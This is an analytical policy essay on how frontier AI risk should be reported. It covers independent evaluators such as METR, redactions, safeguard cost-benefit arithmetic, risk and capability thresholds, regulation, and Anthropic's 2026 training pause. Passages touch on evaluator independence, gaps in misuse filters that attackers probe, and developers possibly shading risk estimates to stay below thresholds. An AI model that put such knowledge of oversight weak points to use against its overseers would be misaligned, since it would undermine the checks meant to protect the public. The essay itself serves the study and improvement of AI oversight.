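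The redactions don't seem to have softened the conclusion, since METR's "about twice as fast" was less comfortable for Anthropic than its own "not yet". But a company could in principle redact the evidence on only one side of a question, and readers would have only the reviewer's word that it hadn't. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on how much faster research could get. He accepts the redactions in exchange for the study and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

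Risk reports can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The later study covered how Anthropic builds its models, which is probably what a competitor would most want to know.

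Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts valuable free access to their models. It also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donor meant the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

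Anthropic's policy bars the reviewers Anthropic must use from having a financial interest in the company, and bars the people involved from having close personal relationships with its staff. The policy's examples of such relationships are family members, romantic partners and housemates, so friendships are presumably allowed.

METR's record is a partial answer to Gyges. In May METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported one of its ratings, and in November, after Gyges wrote, it disagreed with the company about a threshold. An organisation that wanted only to please Anthropic would have done neither. Gyges' point about power is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on anyone's character. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can send its evaluators away.

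Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

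Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these statements who is right. The company may have had good grounds to act, since an employee can break confidentiality while talking to a legitimate evaluator. But even if it did, colleagues who are unsure what they are allowed to share may now tell evaluators less.

### Defences

Fixing the threshold before testing prevents the crudest manipulation, which is changing it after seeing the score. Some thresholds still have to change because they turn out to be ambiguous or to measure the wrong thing. After any change, a developer could judge its models under both the old and new wording for one round. Under that practice, Anthropic would have had to state in August whether its models met the February definition of the weapons threshold, and readers could have decided whether the new definition was better.

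With a public change log, outsiders can make that kind of comparison. Anthropic keeps one, with marked-up copies of most new versions, and this history would be much harder to reconstruct without it. But the log's explanation of the weapons change is a single phrase, and it omits the most useful information an entry could include, which is whether any existing model would have met the old wording.

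Independent estimators gain nothing from an approval, so they have no reason to shade their estimates, and even a penalty of 0.000004 favours the honest answer. But independence doesn't help much if the developer picks the estimator, because it can hire one who sincerely believes the risk is low. A regulator could instead assign estimators or draw them by lot from a qualified list. The estimators would also need a legal right to the evidence, or the developer could still decide what they see.

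Publishing each expert's estimate separately would let readers calculate the average and the median and see how far the panel disagreed. Feynman collected separate estimates at NASA, as he recounts in *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988). He asked three engineers and their manager to write down, without discussing it, the chance that an engine failure would cut a shuttle flight short. Two engineers wrote the equivalent of about 1 in 200, and the third wrote 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, and that NASA judged reliability from past experience, quality control and engineering judgment. When pressed for a number, he gave 1 in 100,000.

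The engineers might have been less frank if a public report had named them. An outside body could collect such estimates and publish them anonymously, but the manager of a four-person team could probably still guess who gave which estimate.

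## Which format serves which decision

Deciding whether to trigger a safeguard that people agreed on in advance, such as stronger filters for any model that scores 70 on a biology test, requires a yes or a no. To decide how much to spend on reducing a risk, for example when setting a budget for screening DNA orders, a government needs to know how large the risk is, because a safeguard worth buying for $5 million may not be worth $500 million.

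### What a safeguard is worth

The usual rule for spending is to buy a safeguard if:

probability × loss × share of the risk removed > cost

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would halve the risk of a $100 billion loss. It breaks even at a probability of:

$50 million / ($100 billion × 0.5) = 0.1%

The lowest band on the US intelligence scale, "almost no chance", starts at 1%, ten times the probability at which the safeguard would break even. At 1%, the safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent $500 million of expected losses. An analyst could correctly write that there is "almost no chance" of the loss, and a minister who read only those words would probably turn down a safeguard well worth buying.

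The break-even probability depends on the price, so no single category can serve every purchase:

| Cost of halving the risk of a $100 billion loss | Break-even probability | Phrase on the US scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million | 0.01% | None |
| $50 million | 0.1% | None |
| $500 million | 1% | Almost no chance (bottom of the band) |
| $5 billion | 10% | Very unlikely |

A rough number is often enough to make a decision. The invented biology assessment had a range of 0.2% to 16%. If it concerned a $100 billion loss, the $50 million safeguard would be worth buying anywhere in that range, but the range would be too wide to decide whether to spend $500 million. A policymaker considering a particular safeguard can therefore ask whether the probability is above its break-even point, which is easier than estimating the probability itself.

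Policymakers can easily overestimate the share of a risk that a safeguard removes. In the biology example, the model accounted for half a percentage point of the 2% risk, so even perfect filters on the model would remove only a quarter of the total. Screening DNA orders might remove more, because it can stop attackers whichever model they use. Safeguards also overlap. If one halves a risk and another halves what is left, the second removes only a quarter of the original risk, so its break-even probability is 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

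The probability and the cost must also cover the same period. If the $50 million safeguard lasts ten years, a risk of only about 0.01% a year is enough to justify it.

The rule treats a 0.1% chance of losing $100 billion the same as a certain loss of $100 million. A government may reasonably pay more than that to avoid a disaster its country could not recover from, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. The rule also requires someone to put a price on deaths, and it doesn't account for whether the people who pay for a safeguard are the ones it protects.

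A developer could run this calculation each time it finished a model, but anyone who wanted to avoid a delay could dispute every input. A trigger agreed in advance avoids that argument, provided someone has worked out where to set it.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose that a company start with a risk threshold, for example that its model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The company would then use a risk model to estimate how capable the model could become, with given safeguards, before the risk exceeded that threshold. That level would become the capability threshold, which the company would mainly rely on for its decisions.

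The earlier figures for the invented biology test can illustrate the conversion: a yearly epidemic risk of 1.5% if the model's true ability is above 70, and 0.3% if it is below. If 0.3% is also the risk without the model, the model adds:

1.2 percentage points × P(true ability above 70)

Suppose the developer will accept an added risk of 0.2 percentage points a year. The chance that the true ability is above 70 must then be no more than one in six. With a standard error of 5 points, the developer should therefore strengthen its safeguards at a score of about 65 rather than 70. If the experts should have estimated 2.7% instead of 1.5%, the right cut-off would be about 63.

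A developer would make the same decisions if it applied the 0.2-point limit directly to each new model, using the same figures. Converting the limit into a test-score threshold lets the developer make its guesses about attackers once, before anyone knows which model they will affect. After that, the developer needs only each model's test score, which outsiders can check.

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for having a risk threshold. A company that knows how much risk it will accept can divide its safety budget consistently across threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It is also less free to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. And it can adopt better safeguards as they appear, because the threshold limits the risk without prescribing particular ones.

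Koessler and colleagues also give arguments against risk thresholds. Estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and a limit on estimated risk gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. AI has so many good and bad uses that its risks are hard to separate from its benefits. Setting a threshold also requires deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, and should play a larger role if the estimates improve. They think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the thresholds.

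The weakness of this compromise is that a bad risk estimate produces a bad capability threshold, which looks more solid than the estimate behind it. A developer that publishes a threshold of 65 should also publish the 0.2 points and the 1.5%, so readers can see when new evidence makes the threshold out of date.

Other experts seem to favour a similar mixture. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, and 166 of the 379 people invited took part. Respondents generally wanted several types of threshold for different purposes, including some defined by capabilities and others by the probability and severity of harm. They also generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and that companies may underestimate risks,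 deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. They wanted companies to disclose publicly when a model exceeds a threshold, but disagreed about what else companies should then do.

The survey is weaker support for risk thresholds than it may appear. Participants did not have to say whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have suggested they were. Jonas Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, so the two papers are not fully independent.

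Companies have rarely put a number on the risk they will accept. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 of them promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by capabilities or by estimates of risk. Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. The closest they found was Google's 2018 promise to proceed with a risky application only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Most frameworks published since then also define capabilities in words, so policymakers usually can't tell what probability of disaster a developer considers tolerable.

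### Why aviation can use one in a billion

Regulators in some other industries state such limits. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average.

Nobody can check this limit by flying a single aircraft, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If an aircraft has three independent systems that do the same job, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any hour, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can measure a rate of 1 in 1,000 by testing. When parts they thought were independent fail together, accident investigators can find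 out why.

AI has no obvious equivalent of the flight hour. If 100 million people each used a model for an hour a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would allow about 36 catastrophes a year. Hours without a catastrophe would also be poor evidence of safety, because almost all of them would come from people writing emails and computer code. A month without a catastrophe would add up to three billion hours, which would normally be good statistical evidence that the rate is below one per billion hours. Regulators would still learn very little about the few dozen people who might want to build a weapon.

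AI models, unlike engine parts, also face attackers who search for ways past their filters, and one who finds a way can share it with everyone else. An accurate failure rate may therefore become useless within days. AI designs also change quickly. Anthropic published ratings for new models five times in 2026, while an airliner can fly for decades with much the same design.

Developers could begin with limits on things they can measure. A company might promise that no more than 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests in a standard test will get past its filters, or that no outside user will have unfiltered access for more than an hour a year. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters would have exceeded the second limit by a factor of thousands. Neither limit is a probability of catastrophe, but aviation's one-in-a-billion figure is also based on simpler measurements like these.

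Britain's approach to nuclear safety may suit AI better, because it combines a trigger for action with a decision about how much to spend on safety. The risk of killing a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means weighing the cost of each safeguard against what it achieves. An AI regulator could use a capability threshold for the upper limit, where it needs to refuse outright, and ask for numeric estimates only in the middle range.

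### What the law asks for

Current laws leave the choice of format mostly to developers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, commits signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. They may do so in words, in numbers or in a mixture. The Code gives three examples:

| Example in the Code | Can a policymaker use it in the spending rule? |
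| --- | --- |
| A score such as "moderate" or "critical" | No |
| "Probability: unlikely" × "impact: high" | Only after guessing both numbers |
| "X-Y%" × "X-Y EUR damage" | Yes |

Even the last example can leave a wide range of expected losses. A 0.1–1% chance of €1–10 billion in damage means an expected loss of €1 million to €100 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would not be worth €60 million anywhere in that range, but it might be worth €10 million.

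The Code relies more on categories for the decision to release a model. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, and may add estimates of the risk itself. They must leave a safety margin that allows for weak testing, safeguards that fail, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. Past accuracy is hard to account for while no developer appears to publish a scored record of its judgments. Signatories that find the risk acceptable and go ahead must tell the EU's AI Office under what foreseeable conditions that finding would no longer hold.

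The Code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may answer with a range of dates or a probability distribution. The AI Office could score these forecasts within a few years, which it can't do with estimates of catastrophe.

The Code is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. By late November 2026, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

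The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It requires large developers to describe their approach to incorporating national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, but not to state risks in numbers. If a standards body recommended a format for risk estimates, these developers would have to explain how they were approaching it, even if the law did not change.

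Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) describes the Act's main duties as filing disclosures, publishing detailed documents on risk management and reporting safety incidents. Large developers must also follow the frameworks they publish. None of these duties determines whether a developer states a risk in words or numbers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act, which might later affect that choice.

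The penalties are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists maximums of $1 million for a first violation in New York and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in an earlier version. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Even for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as large under either law, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue.

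A federal law could still override the states. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that any federal bill should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

### Anthropic's November pause

On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had held back the release and the training of new models. He gave different reasons for the two decisions, though news reports sometimes treated them as one.

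Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

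Separately, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote in his essay that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no safety incident caused the delay (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Both explanations are verdicts that Anthropic's safeguards fell short of a standard. Amodei did not justify either decision with a probability of harm or a rating such as "low". Earlier that month, Anthropic had rated the risk of high-stakes misalignment from Claude Mythos 5.2 "low", so a reader who relied on ratings would not have expected a pause. The two are consistent because the rating covered an existing model and the pause was about more capable ones.

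The verdict about the filters was enough to justify stopping, but outsiders can't check it without knowing the standard. If Anthropic had written that its filters must stop 99.9% of attempts in a given test and that they stopped only 99%, outsiders could have asked to see the test. Outsiders would also need a standard to check a decision to end the delay. Amodei said the delay could continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which leaves the company to decide what would satisfy it.

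Readers also can't tell from a verdict why the delay was six weeks and not three or twenty. Setting the length means deciding how much to delay, so it calls for the spending rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a six-week delay costs $2 billion and cuts the probability of a $1 trillion loss by one-twentieth. The delay breaks even if that probability would otherwise be 4%. Someone who puts it at 10% should support the delay and may want a longer one, while someone who puts it at 1% should consider the delay a waste of money. The real cost is hard to judge. Six weeks matters in a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

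Amodei's legislative proposals also rely on triggers. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he wants to block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. A verdict is sensible here because a regulator has to either allow or block the training or deployment.

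Amodei's verbal description was less useful when he described the goal. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. The two may disagree about how hard the problem is, or they may mean different things by "very small", such as 5% and 0.1%. Either figure would be a large improvement on the 25% chance Amodei has previously given of things going "really, really badly". A government would need to know which figure he meant before deciding how long a slowdown to support.

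### The biology example as a combined report

An assessor who expects several kinds of reader can give a verdict and a probability together. The invented biology assessment might then read:

> The model scored 62, so it has not reached the threshold of 70, but it has passed the early-warning level of 61.8. The previous model scored 45. There is about a 2% probability that, by 31 December 2027, someone using this model will cause a biological incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The 90% range is 0.2% to 16%, with an average of about 4%. Without the model, the same people would have about a 1.5% chance. Confidence is low because the probability depends on four rough estimates and nobody has tested whether the model helps a trained team in a laboratory. If an outside team gets a score of 70 or more, the threshold counts as reached. If a laboratory trial suggests that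 3% of attackers would succeed, rather than 1%, the 2% probability rises to about 6%.

The developer's managers can act on the first paragraph alone, and its early warning means they should start preparing stronger safeguards now. A finance ministry needs the second paragraph and should use the 4% average to calculate expected losses. A research funder would look at the third and pay for a laboratory trial. Everyone can use the fourth to tell when the assessment is out of date. The experiments with intelligence and climate reports also found that printing numbers beside words helps readers understand both.

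Reporting a probability takes much more work than reporting "not reached", because it requires a risk model as well as a test. Companies that have signed the EU's Code already have to give the AI Office most of the same information, so their extra work would mainly be adding numbers. A small developer might reasonably produce a probability only for models that have crossed an early-warning level.

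Readers would also make new mistakes. They might count the same evidence twice. An official who reads "not reached" may decide that 2% is too high and halve it, although the assessor already took the score of 62 into account. "Low confidence" could lead to the same mistake. Readers might also confuse the percentages, since the report gives five for one danger. It omits a sixth, the 5% chance that the model's true ability is above 70, because too many readers would mistake it for the chance of an attack. That figure would have been useful to anyone deciding whether to repeat the test.

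A longer report is easier to quote selectively. In their press releases, the developer could accurately quote "threshold not reached" and a campaigner could accurately quote "up to 16%". Some headlines dropped the time period from Evan Hubinger's one-sentence estimate, so journalists would probably not report four paragraphs together.

The assessor may also be tempted to make the verdict and the probability agree. An assessor who had just written "not reached" would feel awkward publishing a probability of 8%. Having one team run the test and another estimate the probability would help, as long as the second team gets the score and not the verdict.

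Finally, the score and the probability estimate can conflict, so a developer needs to settle beforehand which one governs which decision. Suppose the next model scores 71 but the assessor puts the chance of an attack at only 0.1%. The developer might argue that such a low estimate makes the promised filters unnecessary. If it follows Koessler and colleagues' advice, it will switch them on anyway and use the 0.1% as evidence when it next reviews the threshold. If a model scores 55 but the estimate is 8%, perhaps because many more people are trying to build weapons, the score doesn't trigger the filters, but the government has a strong reason to spend more on screening DNA orders.
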